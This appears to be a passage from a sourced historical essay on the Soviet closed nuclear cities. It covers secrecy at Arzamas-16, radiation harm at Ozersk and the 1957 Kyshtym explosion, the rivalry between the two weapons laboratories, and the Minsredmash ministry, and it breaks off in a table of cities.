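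Sakharov's savings suggest how isolated someone lower in rank was. In 1969 he gave away 139,000 roubles, more than an ordinary person would earn in a hundred years. In a passage of his memoirs quoted by sakharov.space, he explained that he had saved so much partly because in 19 years at the site he had almost never left and had hardly spoken with anyone, even relatives.

### The American design and who knew about it

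The June 1946 order directed KB-11 to build two bombs, the plutonium RDS-1 and the uranium RDS-2, corresponding to the two types the United States had used the year before. Much of what Soviet leaders knew about the plutonium bomb came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British nuclear programme who worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, during the war. He confessed to being a Soviet agent in early 1950, according to Physics Today's *The Secret of the Soviet Hydrogen Bomb*.

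Beria insisted that the first Soviet device be an exact copy of the American one, according to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive. The leadership wanted an explosion as early as possible, whatever it took, and the American design had already worked.

Only the project's leaders knew where the design had come from. Kurchatov assessed the intelligence and compared it with Soviet results, and Khariton was also in a position to know. Hargittai writes that the other scientists simply received problems to solve. This frustrated them because they had ideas of their own and could not use them. The secrecy protected the spies, but it also kept capable physicists from knowing why their superiors favoured one solution over another. They had more room for invention on the hydrogen bomb, since there was less intelligence to copy.

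Around 1993, former secret service officers began to claim much of the credit for the first bomb. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov rejected the idea that spies rather than physicists had produced it. In the same year, Khariton said publicly that the bomb was based on Fuchs's material. These statements are compatible because, even with Fuchs's design, Soviet engineers still had to make detonators that fired together and measure how metals behave under enormous pressure, and others had to produce the plutonium.

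Chernyshev argues that intelligence mattered most until 1945 and that the Soviet Union's own work mattered most from 1946 to 1949. This dating favors the institute, which was founded in 1946, and fits poorly with the fact that its first bomb was a copy. Chernyshev is more convincing in arguing that a government decision to speed up the project before August 1945 would hardly have produced a bomb sooner, because the country lacked uranium.

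KB-11 was supposed to have the plutonium bomb ready by 1 January 1948, but the test took place on 29 August 1949, about twenty months late. Whatever problems the designers still had, they could not have tested the bomb much sooner, because its plutonium parts were finished only that month. According to Chernyshev, the leadership moved the deadline and punished nobody harshly for the delay. Hargittai repeats a grimmer story, attributed only to "some sources", that those who would have been shot if the test had failed received the highest award when it succeeded.

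### Did the closed city come from the Gulag or from Los Alamos?

Historians disagree about where the Soviet leadership got its model for the closed city. Siddiqi traces it to the camps, citing the secret police's papers. The camps had rules on controlling prisoners' letters in August 1939, and the police wrote instructions for their pass system in 1943, well before anyone fenced Sarov. In May 1948 the interior ministry gave its special camps code names, less than a month after Ozersk changed how it addressed its mail.

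The same organisations also worked in both places. Beria oversaw the atomic project, and the interior ministry built KB-11. The planning institute that designed it, GSPI-11, had come under Beria's control in September 1945.

Kate Brown, a historian of the plutonium towns, stresses American influence on the Soviet closed cities. The title of her 2011 article calls the closed nuclear city "made in America", and her book *Plutopia* (2013) compares American and Soviet atomic cities. The order of events supports her view. The United States had built Los Alamos and the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, before the Soviet Union had any nuclear city, and the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs had worked at Los Alamos. Soviet leaders could learn the general outline even without spies, from the American government's published account of its bomb project, by the physicist Henry Smyth. A Soviet publisher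 printed 30,000 copies of it in 1946. The scientists at Arzamas-16 also saw the likeness and nicknamed their laboratory "Los Arzamas".

The nickname is weak evidence that Soviet officials modelled Arzamas-16 on Los Alamos, because the scientists did not plan the city. Copying an American bomb does not prove that officials also copied the town where it was designed. Any government that wanted to test large explosive charges in secret would have looked for a remote site and fenced it. At least 15 Gulag camps supplied builders for the nuclear sites, but this does not rule out copying, because a Soviet ministry copying Los Alamos in every detail would probably have used prisoners too.

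Siddiqi's evidence is stronger on how the authorities controlled people. The passes, censored letters and exile of released builders all had close precedents in the camps, and the officials in charge had used such methods for years. Brown's evidence is stronger on the laboratory itself, where theorists, explosives experts and engineers worked together on one weapon at an isolated site. But the laboratory also had a partial Soviet precedent, because the police had gathered aircraft designers in a fenced camp at Bolshevo in 1938, five years before Los Alamos opened.

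Brown takes the camps into account, and has written elsewhere of a "continuum of incarcerated space" that included many kinds of restricted place. The two founding orders of 1946 mention no American site, but this is weak evidence against her argument because the officials who wrote the orders were hiding the source of the bomb design from most of their own scientists.

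## Ozersk, the plutonium city: privileges, radiation and a hidden accident

The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a plant in the southern Urals. It was Plant 817 in secret documents and is now known as Mayak ("lighthouse"). Its permanent staff lived a few kilometres away in Ozersk, whose postal name was Chelyabinsk-40 until 1966 and then Chelyabinsk-65.

A plutonium plant is harder to hide than a design laboratory. Mayak had nuclear reactors, which turned a little of their uranium into plutonium, and a chemical works, which dissolved the uranium to extract the plutonium. The reactors needed constant cooling. Planners first proposed a remote site near the Ufa River, but on 14 November 1945 Igor Kurchatov wrote to Beria asking to move it. In the letter, which Bukharin quotes, he explained that water in the cooling towers would reach about 80°C and the steam would reveal the plant,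 especially in winter. At Lake Kyzyltash, the plant could use lake water for cooling and would not need towers. The main objection was that enemy pilots could navigate by the lake, but Kurchatov found this unconvincing because the district had many lakes of similar shape.

Beria's committee chose the lake, Kyzyltash. That choice also determined where the plant's waste would go, because the lake drains into the Techa, a small, slow river that supplied villages downstream. The first site might not have been safer, since the Ufa, though it carries more water, flows to a large city.

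### What residents received

The first people at the site got very little. *Качество жизни строителей и жителей г. Озерска в зоне особого режима* (Махновец и Шимон, 2018) describes 2,000 soldiers arriving in April 1946 to live in dugouts, while other builders slept in rented livestock sheds. That winter the workshops had no roof, heating or window glass. Smoke from open braziers darkened the workshops at midday and left workers staggering by evening, while a band played marches nonstop beside them. From 1947 a worker who produced double the quota could claim 100 grams of vodka and 25 cigarettes a day. Workers who were not prisoners could also get extra meat, fat, vegetables and milk, which mattered a great deal after the drought of 1946.

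The comfortable town came later, as Kate Brown explained in *Plutopia*, a 2017 Carnegie Council interview. The single men who built the plant drank and fought, and managers did not want people like that handling plutonium. They decided that married workers with children would be more dependable, and built the town to attract them. Security officials also selected workers by nationality, hiring mostly Russians and Ukrainians and treating the local Bashkirs and Tatars as a threat.

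Stalin had already approved the principle, telling Kurchatov that Russia was poor but "not so poor that a few can't live well", according to *Plutopia*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2013 talk by Brown.

Brown puts wages in Ozersk at 30 percent above those of other workers in the area. Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia* gives a supplement of 15 to 20 percent for closed towns in general. The shops may have mattered more than the pay, since shops elsewhere in the country often had little to sell. In 1959 the average resident of Ozersk consumed about 43 kilograms of meat and 126 kilograms of milk products, twice the average for Chelyabinsk province. The meat came to less than a kilogram a week, which was plentiful only by local standards.

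The town also had more doctors and hospital beds per resident than the country as a whole, and some of its schoolteachers had doctorates. In the early years, residents saw new films before Muscovites did, because the deputy interior minister who approved films for release was working at the site. In the early 1960s, a speaker at a municipal meeting said that the town was on no map but many people envied its living conditions. The historian Coumel (2026) quotes the remark in *La fabrique de l'arme nucléaire dans la guerre froide*, a review of Brown's book.

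These privileges depended on a job at the plant. Only its workers and their families could live in the town, so a worker who was dismissed could lose the family's flat, school places and access to the shops. Residents could see in neighbouring towns what life was like without them.

### Privilege, fear and silence

Brown called her book *Plutopia*, from "plutonium" and "utopia". She argues that people in Ozersk and in Richland, the town attached to the Hanford plant, gave up political rights and control over their health in exchange for a good standard of living. *Plutonium Towns in the Cold War* (Hamblin, 2014) summarises her finding that the American government and its contractors put more resources into Richland's amenities than into protecting its residents' health.

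In support, Brown points out that 40,000 to 50,000 people worked at these plants over four decades, and that she could find only one whistleblower at Mayak, a KGB officer. That is weak evidence of contentment, because no Soviet newspaper would have printed the story and the source would have gone to prison. Hanford is better evidence for her case, because nobody there spoke out until the 1980s, although Americans risked much less by doing so.

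Residents' behavior after 1991 also fits her argument. They voted to keep the fence and the guards. When the state stopped paying wages on time in the mid-1990s, nuclear workers in the closed cities went on strike repeatedly, according to NTI's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities*. As late as 2016, The Guardian's *The graveyard of the Earth* reported that most people in Ozersk did not want to leave and thought of themselves as Russia's "chosen ones". But by the 1990s the fence also kept out crime and poverty, so the vote is weak evidence of why people had obeyed forty years earlier.

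In the late 1940s, Ozersk offered workers few privileges that could have earned their loyalty. Workers reported to a commandant every week, and some of the exiles and labour conscripts ran away and were caught. Bukharin attributes obedience in this period largely to fear of punishment, strengthened by real patriotism and a sense of purpose. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran the plutonium purification shop, wrote that workers risked "losing health and losing freedom".

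Privilege therefore explains why people stayed from the later 1950s onwards much better than why they obeyed in 1949. But Brown's evidence is thinnest for the later period. Coumel notes that only two of the roughly twenty archives and collections she used were in Russia, and finds her less precise on the last Soviet decades, when Ozersk was most prosperous. He also thinks she sometimes draws conclusions too quickly, for instance when she suggests without proof that delays in building Ozersk helped bring Beria down.

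### What the workers did not know

Secrecy at Mayak extended to the materials workers handled. Officials banned the words "uranium" and "plutonium" and used code names that differed from plant to plant and changed from time to time. Ordinary uranium was called "lead", "tar", "phosphorus" and "bismuth" at various times. Gladyshev's staff put plutonium paste into a box and passed it to the next plant without knowing how much was inside, and, he wrote, "it was not recommended for us to know". Even when he later became the plant's chief engineer, he did not know the production plan, which only the director knew.

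Not knowing the quantity was dangerous because too much plutonium in one vessel can start a chain reaction, as happened at Mayak in March 1953. Gladyshev wrote that the security rules "bordered on insanity" and often threatened workers' safety.

In *Empire of Calamity*, Brown adds that security officials made workers memorise complicated blueprints and procedures but kept them ignorant of what the substances could do to them. Managers, who knew more, compared the plant to a battlefront where some people had to die, Brown says.

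The first reactor broke down in 1948, within a day of reaching its planned power, when uranium blocks overheated and fused to the graphite around them. The same failure happened again on the 36th day, but the managers kept the reactor running, and workers received a year's radiation dose within days.

*Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*, a study of the city's residents, gives average external doses of around 200 milligray a year or more until 1953. That is about ten times the yearly average that international guidelines now allow for nuclear workers. Some people accumulated as much as 10 gray over their careers, and half that dose can be fatal if received all at once. About a quarter of the workforce were women.

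Workers also inhaled plutonium dust, especially between 1949 and 1958, when they had no respirators. Inhaled plutonium stays in the body and keeps irradiating it, but radiation badges worn on clothing do not detect it. The plant issued badges from the beginning, but doctors did not systematically test urine for plutonium until the early 1970s, according to *Radiation Risks of Leukemia, Lymphoma and Multiple Myeloma Incidence*. As a result, researchers have plutonium dose estimates for only 38 percent of the workers in the two most exposed plants.

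Staff received real medical care. They had thorough check-ups five to seven times a year, and doctors could move people with worrying results to cleaner work. Angelina Guskova, a neurologist who treated acute radiation poisoning there in 1951, pressed team leaders to take contaminated workers off the most dangerous jobs, which saved some of them. Brown counts about twenty deaths from radiation among the civilian staff and thousands of people contaminated to some degree. But she estimates that doctors never monitored 90 percent of those who worked on the site, mainly soldiers, prisoners and itinerant labourers. These people dug trenches in radioactive soil and repaired contaminated pipes, then left, so any later illness developed elsewhere.

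The town's health statistics still looked excellent. In 1950–54 Ozersk had 6.3 deaths a year per thousand people, compared with 9.4 nationally. Махновец and Шимон credit better medical care. Brown calls the picture a mirage, because the residents were mostly young, well fed and carefully selected. Her argument is stronger, since the death rate is not adjusted for age and a birth rate nearly twice the national one shows how young the town was. Medical staff nevertheless quoted such figures to reassure residents.

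### The Techa river

The villages downstream did not have Ozersk's check-ups or shops. When Mayak ran out of storage tanks, its managers began to pour highly radioactive waste into the Techa. Brown puts the total at 3.2 million curies, most of it dumped between 1949 and 1951. (A curie is the radioactivity of about one gram of radium.) About 28,000 people lived along the river, and nobody told them that the water they drank, washed in and used on their farms was contaminated.

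In 1951 inspectors found contamination everywhere along the Techa River, and the plant diverted its most radioactive waste to Karachai, a small lake with no outlet. Waste that was less radioactive kept flowing into the river until 1956.

Doctors then monitored the villagers, drawing blood every year, opening a file on every newborn and following families for four generations. Brown argues that Soviet scientists could study how chronic low doses affect people precisely because the state controlled the findings. By contrast, a former acting director of the US National Cancer Institute told her that no scientist there had wanted to study the link between radiation and cancer, because it would have been "political".

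The doctors saw fatigue, aches, anaemia and premature ageing, and eventually diagnosed a chronic radiation syndrome. Officials later blamed drinking, inbreeding or fear of radiation instead. Brown says 97 percent of people in these communities have at least one chronic health problem, but without a figure for similar villages on a clean river, it is impossible to tell how much of this the waste caused.

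### The explosion of 29 September 1957

After 1951 Mayak kept more of its most dangerous waste in underground steel tanks. The waste was radioactive enough to heat itself, so the tanks needed cooling. In one of them the cooling failed, the liquid evaporated, and on the afternoon of 29 September 1957 the dried salts exploded. The explosion was chemical, but it threw out about 20 million curies of radioactive material, which Coumel estimates was a quarter to a third of the release from Chernobyl in 1986. Around nine-tenths of the material fell close to the tank, and the wind carried the rest north-east, away from Ozersk.

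The blast broke every window in a nearby barracks. A sentry who had taken cover in a well climbed out and asked whether war had begun, and an officer told him to put on a gas mask and carry on. The soldiers washed for hours in the bathhouse but could not get the contamination off their skin. They also had to keep carrying contaminated weapons because the stores refused to take them. Other tanks could have exploded too, so workers drilled through a concrete wall to get water to them. It was safe to stay there for only two or three minutes.

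In Ozersk, crews washed the streets daily and technicians checked flats for radiation. On the second day, a technician at a checkpoint stopped Yefim Slavsky, the new head of the nuclear ministry, and asked him to rinse his boots. Slavsky threw them onto the roadside and walked around the plant's offices in his socks, and afterwards everyone obeyed the checkpoints.

Махновец and Шимон give the contaminated area as 1,000 square kilometres, with 272,000 people in 217 settlements. These figures cannot describe the same territory, because farming country in the Urals is far less densely populated than that. The heavily contaminated strip covered 1,000 square kilometres and had roughly 10,000 residents. The 272,000 people lived across the whole trace, which covered some 20,000 square kilometres, most of it only lightly contaminated.

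The authorities eventually moved between 10,000 and 12,000 people. They evacuated the three nearest villages within about ten days, but most of the others waited eight months or more. In the village of Berdyanish, technicians told the children that their radiation meters could detect who had eaten the most porridge, and the children happily held out their stomachs. Soldiers drove the cattle into silage pits and shot them. Villagers did not want to leave and insisted that they could see no "dirt". One heavily contaminated Tatar village was on the evacuation plan, but the authorities never moved its residents.

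For two months the authorities forbade any mention of the accident. Even the head of the plant's medical department did not know the true contamination figures.

### How the accident became known abroad

Outsiders usually call it the Kyshtym disaster, after the nearest town that appeared on maps. In the spring of 1958, a Danish newspaper reported rumours of a nuclear accident in the Soviet Union, but the subject received little attention for nearly twenty years.

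In November 1976 Zhores Medvedev, by then living in London, mentioned the explosion in a *New Scientist* article about Soviet dissidents. He assumed Western experts already knew about it. Sir John Hill, who chaired Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, called the story rubbish because he did not believe buried waste could explode in this way. The following month Lev Tumerman, a Soviet biophysicist who had emigrated to Israel, described driving through the area in 1960. Only the villages' chimneys remained, and road signs told drivers to close their windows and not to stop for the next twenty or thirty kilometres.

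The CIA had been collecting reports of an accident in the area since the late 1950s. In 1977 it released heavily censored versions of some of them after a freedom-of-information request from an anti-nuclear group founded by the campaigner Ralph Nader. Nader suspected that the agency had kept quiet to protect the American nuclear industry. That is possible, but intelligence agencies routinely withhold such material to protect their sources, and these reports were vague about what had happened.

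Medvedev worked out much of the rest from the Soviet Union's own scientific journals. Biologists had published papers on how plants, fish and deer took up radioactive strontium, and censors had removed the location and cause of the contamination. But the papers described large lakes and herds of animals, which implied an area far too large for a deliberate experiment. He published the argument as a book in 1979. Scientists at Oak Ridge, an American nuclear laboratory, came to a similar view and noticed that the names of more than thirty small communities had disappeared from Soviet maps. But in 1982 two researchers at Los Alamos argued that years of careless waste disposal explained the contamination better than one explosion.

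Soviet officials confirmed the accident in the summer of 1989. By then, Chernobyl had forced the censors to let Soviet authors write about the real condition of the nuclear industry.

### Did secrecy make the harm worse?

Coumel thinks that absolute secrecy amplified the consequences of the 1957 explosion, and that this sharply distinguishes the Soviet case from the American one. The explosion itself is harder to blame on secrecy. Mayak's managers were in a hurry and short of money, and Brown argues that they skimped on training, equipment and radiation monitoring. She also estimates that Mayak and Hanford each released about 350 million curies over the decades, mostly in normal operation. Hanford was also secret, though less so, so it is a poor guide to what an open plant would have done.

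*Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, another study of the Mayak workforce, attributes workers' doses to inadequate knowledge of the materials, and in 1948 nobody had much experience of running such a plant. But the same study finds that average external doses were substantially higher than at Hanford, which handled the same materials and had started only a few years earlier. Haste probably explains more of that difference than secrecy does, although workers who did not know the danger were in a poor position to demand protection.

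The case against secrecy is strongest for the people who lived outside the closed city. A warning in 1949 would have given people along the Techa a reason to dig wells and keep their cattle away from the river. If the authorities had disclosed the 1957 explosion, families who waited months for evacuation could have been more careful about what they ate, and the villagers of Berdyanish would have known why they had to leave.

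## Chelyabinsk-70, the second nuclear weapons laboratory

In 1955 the Soviet government founded a second nuclear weapons design laboratory, about 20 kilometres north of Ozersk, to work alongside Arzamas-16 and compete with it. Its name in secret papers was Research Institute No. 1011. Its town, now Snezhinsk, had several postal names before officials settled on Chelyabinsk-70 in 1966.

The United States already had two such laboratories. The second, Livermore in California, opened in 1952 after the physicist Edward Teller and others complained that Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly.

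### Why the government wanted another laboratory

A decree of 26 March 1954 called for a *dubler* (which can mean a duplicate or an understudy) of KB-11, the design bureau at Arzamas-16. On 7 July Igor Kurchatov and two leaders of the nuclear ministry wrote to the prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, about where to put the new laboratory. An official history of the laboratory, *Во главе науки ядерного центра на Урале* (Водолага, Волошин and Кузнецов, 2020), reprints the letter. Because Arzamas-16 was in European Russia, the three men wanted a site far from the borders, but also close to industrial cities and to the ministry's other plants. They chose the Kasli district in the Urals, 1,200 kilometres from Arzamas-16. They rejected Siberia because they thought a laboratory there would be too hard to staff.

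The letter supports wartime survival as a motive, but it was evidently not the only priority, since Siberia would have been safer and the chosen site was next to an obvious target, the country's oldest plutonium plant. A reserve laboratory still fit a wider policy. Bukharin counts Chelyabinsk-70 among six "second-line" nuclear cities that were added to the four oldest.

Overcrowding at Arzamas-16 is also well documented. In December 1950 Yuli Khariton and two deputies warned Beria that KB-11 was badly short of housing and did not have enough workshop capacity, designers or people to do calculations. One of those deputies was Kirill Shchelkin, a specialist in detonation. When officials met at Arzamas-16 in the summer of 1954 to plan the new laboratory, Kurchatov proposed Shchelkin as its scientific head, saying the old site had become too cramped for both Shchelkin and Khariton. In its founding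 order of 5 April 1955, the ministry said the laboratory was meant to strengthen work on new weapons and let more scientists and designers develop.

Another practical reason for a second laboratory was the need for space. Soviet designers expected bigger hydrogen bombs to need larger masses of ordinary explosive, and Arzamas-16 had limited room for such experiments. The American tests of spring 1954, three of which exceeded ten megatons, made the problem look urgent. Space became less important once the designers settled on a better method, which uses radiation from an atomic explosion to compress the thermonuclear fuel. They had done so by December, before construction of the laboratory began.

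The evidence that competition was a motive comes from later accounts. In 1987 Khariton said that no field of science could develop intensively as a monopoly, and that a new generation had become capable of working independently. Georgy Tsyrkov, who by then ran the ministry's weapons department, gave two reasons for the second laboratory, competition and the possible destruction of KB-11. VNIITF's *History*, a page by the present-day institute, gives both and adds faster weapons development. Bukharin and colleagues add that the laboratories could review each other's work. Neither the July letter nor the decree that followed mentions competition, though the founders may well have thought of all this in 1954.

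Neither document cites Livermore, though its existence was public and officials could hardly have missed the example. Водолага and colleagues, in a later list of reasons for founding the Urals laboratory, include the fear that the Soviet Union would fall behind because the United States had two laboratories. The two foundings differed politically. Livermore's supporters had campaigned against the leadership of Los Alamos, whereas Khariton helped plan the Urals laboratory and signed its design brief.

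### Shchelkin, Vasilyev and the young staff

The laboratory nearly ended up in Chelyabinsk, an ordinary city. Shchelkin's son Felix recalled in a memoir that Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, offered a new workshop at the Chelyabinsk tractor factory and a tenth of the flats being built in the city. Shchelkin objected that nobody could put a hydrogen bomb works there and threatened to resign if the plan went ahead. Khrushchev walked out of the meeting, telling a colleague to give Shchelkin whatever he asked for.

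The director until 1961 was Dmitry Vasilyev, an engineer who had managed a wartime tank factory and then the nuclear plant at Sverdlovsk-45. Shchelkin was both scientific director and chief designer. The theorist Yevgeny Zababakhin came from Arzamas-16 as Shchelkin's deputy, succeeded him in 1960 and, according to VNIITF's *History of the Institute*, stayed in the post for 25 years.

Soldiers did most of the building, and the construction force numbered about 10,000 in July 1956. The first scientists moved into the former Laboratory B by Lake Sungul, where Shchelkin got the house of its German scientific head. He and Vasilyev once met a night train of graduates and their families, fed them and handed out keys to flats. They also worried that so many bachelors in the forest would neglect science, so they recruited a group of young women trained as programmers, almost all of whom soon married.

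Bukharin and colleagues write that about a third of the staff of Arzamas-16 moved to the Urals. If so, few of them were senior. In January 1958 Shchelkin complained to the Communist Party leadership that an institute of more than 2,000 people had only two doctors of science and ten holders of the lower research degree. About twenty others deserved that degree but were too busy to finish the formalities. Some researchers had already applied to leave for the Academy of Sciences' new Siberian branch, the organisation behind Akademgorodok. The laboratory therefore depended heavily on new graduates selected from the country's best universities.

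Andrei Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that the ministry favoured the Urals laboratory, probably in part because fewer of the leaders there were Jewish. Officials joked that it was "Egypt" and Arzamas-16 was "Israel". This is evidence of prejudice in the ministry, but much weaker evidence that ethnicity influenced who moved to the Urals. Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, the best-known Jewish physicists at Arzamas-16, led its science and its theoretical work respectively, so the ministry had good reason to keep them there anyway. The founding letter and decree do not mention nationality, but this proves little because officials had no need to write such a preference down.

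### From an untested giant to most of the arsenal

The new team started work while still at Arzamas-16. It had to calculate how much more powerful the first Soviet hydrogen bomb would become if its diameter were increased to two metres or more. This was a fallback in case the new two-stage design, RDS-37, failed. The RDS-37 test succeeded on 22 November 1955, and the ministry then asked the laboratory for something far more ambitious.

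The result, Device 202, was a 26-tonne bomb designed to yield 50 megatons, though the designers proposed testing it at about 20. It was ready in the autumn of 1956, less than a year after the order. But nobody had studied how such an explosion at Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic test site, would affect the surrounding region, and some feared fallout over Scandinavia. The government postponed the test, then cancelled it in May 1957. By then specialists had also pointed out that a bomber carrying such a load would be easy to shoot down, and that several dispersed explosions would be more effective than one with the same total yield.

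The laboratory carried out its first successful thermonuclear tests in 1957. One device yielded 1.6 megatons over Novaya Zemlya on 24 September, and another design entered service the same year. Livermore's first two nuclear tests failed in 1953, but it had fewer experienced weapon designers than Chelyabinsk-70, where many designers had worked on RDS-37.

VNIITF describes the 1957 weapon as the first Soviet thermonuclear explosive that the army accepted, but Bukharin and colleagues date the production of thermonuclear bombs at Arzamas-16 to 1954. Those were presumably earlier, single-stage bombs, which would make the Urals weapon the first two-stage one in service. Arzamas-16 deserves much of the credit for the principle behind it. The theorist Lev Feoktistov, who worked at both laboratories, acknowledged this but stressed the difference between a first experimental device and one that factories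 can produce in series.

Chelyabinsk-70 designed about twenty types of aircraft bomb, sixteen types of warhead for submarine missiles, and ten types of nuclear artillery shell and mine. It also made special explosives for civilian uses such as seismic surveys and closing off gas channels, and Soviet engineers used them in 70 explosions between 1968 and 1988. By the late 1960s the laboratory had so many projects that the ministry transferred its air-defence warhead work to Arzamas-16.

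Feoktistov claimed that in the 1970s Chelyabinsk-70 had designed more than two-thirds of the nuclear charges in service, with a third as many staff as its rival. Bukharin and colleagues give lower shares for 1997, about 60 percent of strategic warheads and over half of tactical ones. They put its share of the navy's warheads at only 50 percent, which contradicts Feoktistov's claim that the navy and air force used only its designs. These percentages are a weak measure of quality, because the ministry decided which laboratory worked on which weapon.

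### How two secret laboratories competed

The rule against naming closed cities also applied to Chelyabinsk-70, so Shchelkin's family called it "Geneva" at home. Secrecy was much less strict between senior designers, many of whom had been colleagues. KB-11 invited people from the new laboratory to the RDS-37 test, and in 1956 Shchelkin ordered his deputies to agree on a schedule with KB-11 for joint work on a warhead for the Buran missile.

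Boris Litvinov, a chief designer at Chelyabinsk-70, said that the two laboratories developed weapons independently but reviewed each other's work at every stage, from the first idea to the test results. The mathematician Valentin Kuropatenko described the reviews as fierce. Each side tried to show that its own device was better, and revisions and further arguments followed.

Device 202 shows how a review worked. Sakharov led a commission that checked the theory, and Yevgeny Negin, also from Arzamas-16, led one that checked the drawings and manufacture. A military representative then compared the finished device with its documents. Another commission oversaw flight trials of the bomb. Sakharov's commission included Zababakhin and Yuri Romanov, who had directed the calculations under review. They could answer questions quickly, but their membership made the commission somewhat less independent.

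Nuclear tests were a stricter way to judge the designs. The laboratories sometimes tested similar devices, and only one of each pair entered service. The ministry and the government made the final decisions, and the military checked the product. Tsyrkov, who headed the ministry's weapons department from 1965 to 1996, had worked at KB-11 and then as Shchelkin's deputy, so he knew both laboratories. Soviet missile designers also competed with one another.

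It is harder to establish whether the reviews caught errors. Kuropatenko said they led to improvements, but in the passages Водолага and colleagues quote, neither he nor Litvinov gives an example of a fault the other laboratory found. The errors described in the same book came to light in other ways. Before the first hydrogen bomb test in 1953, an experiment with the bomb's explosive shell went badly wrong. Tsyrkov, then at KB-11, later worked out that rainwater had collected in one of the explosive lenses, and the team confirmed it by repeating the experiment with water inside. A rival laboratory would probably not have spotted this by reading the drawings. In 1954 a smaller atomic device from KB-11 failed completely in a test, and nobody found out why.

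Relations between the two laboratories were often poor. Zababakhin recalled that he and others had expected KB-11 to help the laboratory that had grown out of it. Shchelkin told them not to count on any goodwill, and Zababakhin said Shchelkin turned out to be completely right. Feoktistov said that Arzamas-16 sometimes put forward its own version when the ministry had planned to test a device from the Urals. According to one story, Shchelkin learned of one such move while his device was on its way to the test site, and he turned the train around. The rivalry extended to the towns. Yefim Slavsky, of the nuclear ministry, refused Chelyabinsk-70 an indoor swimming pool because Arzamas-16 did not have one. Shchelkin and Vasilyev secretly dug the foundations, got permission from another authority while Slavsky was away, and put nearly all the town's builders on the job.

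### Waste or protection

The two laboratories duplicated much of each other's work. The state paid for another closed city, which had about 20,000 residents by 1960, and split its few experienced weapon scientists between two sites. The laboratories also carried out overlapping atmospheric tests. In an article that Kurchatov commissioned in 1957, Sakharov estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually harm or kill about 10,000 people. Felix Shchelkin thought that unnecessary tests weighed on his father, Kirill, who left the laboratory in 1960, aged 49, with heart disease and bad relations with Slavsky.

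Some of the duplicated work proved useful. In 1961 KB-11 used design documents, surviving hardware and safety methods from Device 202 for its own bomb, the most powerful ever exploded. The space programme adopted the parachute system.

Kuropatenko argued that competition had cost the country very little and had an enormous effect. But he had spent his career at one of the competing laboratories, and a closed city with its own weapons laboratory was expensive. The better argument for having two laboratories is that their leaders could back different ideas. Khrushchev liked very large bombs, and Arzamas-16 kept raising the yields. Shchelkin thought this was a mistake and pushed for small, light warheads. He asked whether 20 or 50 kilotons would not be enough to paralyse a city the size of Moscow. Feoktistov considered miniaturisation Chelyabinsk-70's greatest military achievement. Livermore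 also made its name with a compact warhead, for the Polaris submarine missile.

KB-11 might have moved to smaller warheads even without a second laboratory, because it had been shrinking its atomic bombs since 1951 and missiles could not carry very heavy warheads. But a designer who disagreed with KB-11's leaders would have had nowhere else to build a weapon. Chelyabinsk-70 provided an alternative because it had independent leaders, a separate workshop and access to the test sites. It could have done so even if the two laboratories had known about each other's work.

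## Minsredmash, the secret ministry that ran the nuclear cities

The competing laboratories at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 both belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, or Minsredmash, which also owned the plutonium works at Ozersk, the uranium mines, and the shops where nuclear workers bought their meat. By the late 1980s the Soviet nuclear complex had some 150 institutes and plants and more than a million employees, according to Bukharin and colleagues. It grew partly by taking over what other branches of the government already had.

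### From Beria's committee to a ministry

The takeovers began on 8 December 1944, when Stalin moved uranium mining from the commissariat for non-ferrous metals to the secret police, under Beria. Medvedev points out that even rich ore contained only about a tenth of one percent uranium, so the mines needed a great many workers, and the police could supply prisoners. In May 1945 Stalin ordered the creation of a single mining combine for Central Asia, and a secret police colonel became its first director.

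After Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) gave Beria's nine-man Special Committee authority over all work on atomic energy. Its edict also barred outside organisations from interfering in the project's administration, or even asking about its work, without special permission. Only two members, Igor Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were physicists. Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran the state planning agency, may have been just as useful, because he could put the bomb ahead of other claims on steel and machine tools. Kapitsa left within months, after complaining to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could not read the score.

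The First Chief Directorate, set up at the end of August 1945, managed the project from day to day. Boris Vannikov, who had run munitions production during the war, headed it. The government transferred dozens of institutes, design bureaus and factories to it.

Novouralsk is an example of such a transfer. The project needed a large building for enriching uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235 until it can be used in a bomb. The aviation industry had nearly finished a U-shaped factory in the Urals with 50,000 square metres of floor space, close to a railway, power lines and two deep artificial lakes. On 1 December 1945 the government decided to build an enrichment plant, and the directorate chose this site. Work on the plant and a town for its staff began in January.

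Minsredmash dates from 26 June 1953, the day Beria's rivals arrested him. It took over the First Chief Directorate and kept most of its people and habits. Its dull name was an imperfect disguise. That April, CIA's *Medium Machine Industry Ministry* (1953) had described a Hungarian ministry with almost the same title, which concealed arms production at 1,300 enterprises. The Soviet ministry's existence was public, but what it made was not. In March 1955 Pravda (1955) announced that Avraami Zavenyagin, one of Beria's old deputies, would replace Vyacheslav Malyshev as minister.

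Zavenyagin died at the end of 1956, and his successor lasted only a few months. Yefim Slavsky took over in July 1957 and stayed for 29 years, serving under five party leaders. He had been a cavalryman in the Civil War and a manager in the aluminium industry, then helped run the plutonium works at Ozersk, so he knew nuclear production better than almost any politician who might have questioned him. Most of the growth of the nuclear arsenal took place while he was minister.

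### The ten cities

Most of the details below come from Bukharin and colleagues. A city's founding date could refer to a decree, the arrival of the first builders or the start of production. Bukharin and colleagues date Ozersk to 1948, when the first reactor started, although the first builders had arrived in 1946.

| Soviet name | Name now | Founded | Population, late 1990s | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
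| Sverdlovsk-44 | Novouralsk | 1945 | 96,000 | Enriched uranium |
| Arzamas-16 | Sarov | 1946 | 83,000 | Weapons design, warhead assembly |
| Chelyabinsk-65 | Ozersk | 1946 | 88,000 | Plutonium, tritium, warhead parts |
| Sverdlovsk-45 | Lesnoy | 1947 | 58,000 | Enriched uranium, later warhead assembly |
| Tomsk-7 | Seversk | 1949 | 110,000 | Plutonium, enriched uranium, warhead parts |
| Krasnoyarsk-26 | Zheleznogorsk | 1950 | 100,000 | Plutonium |
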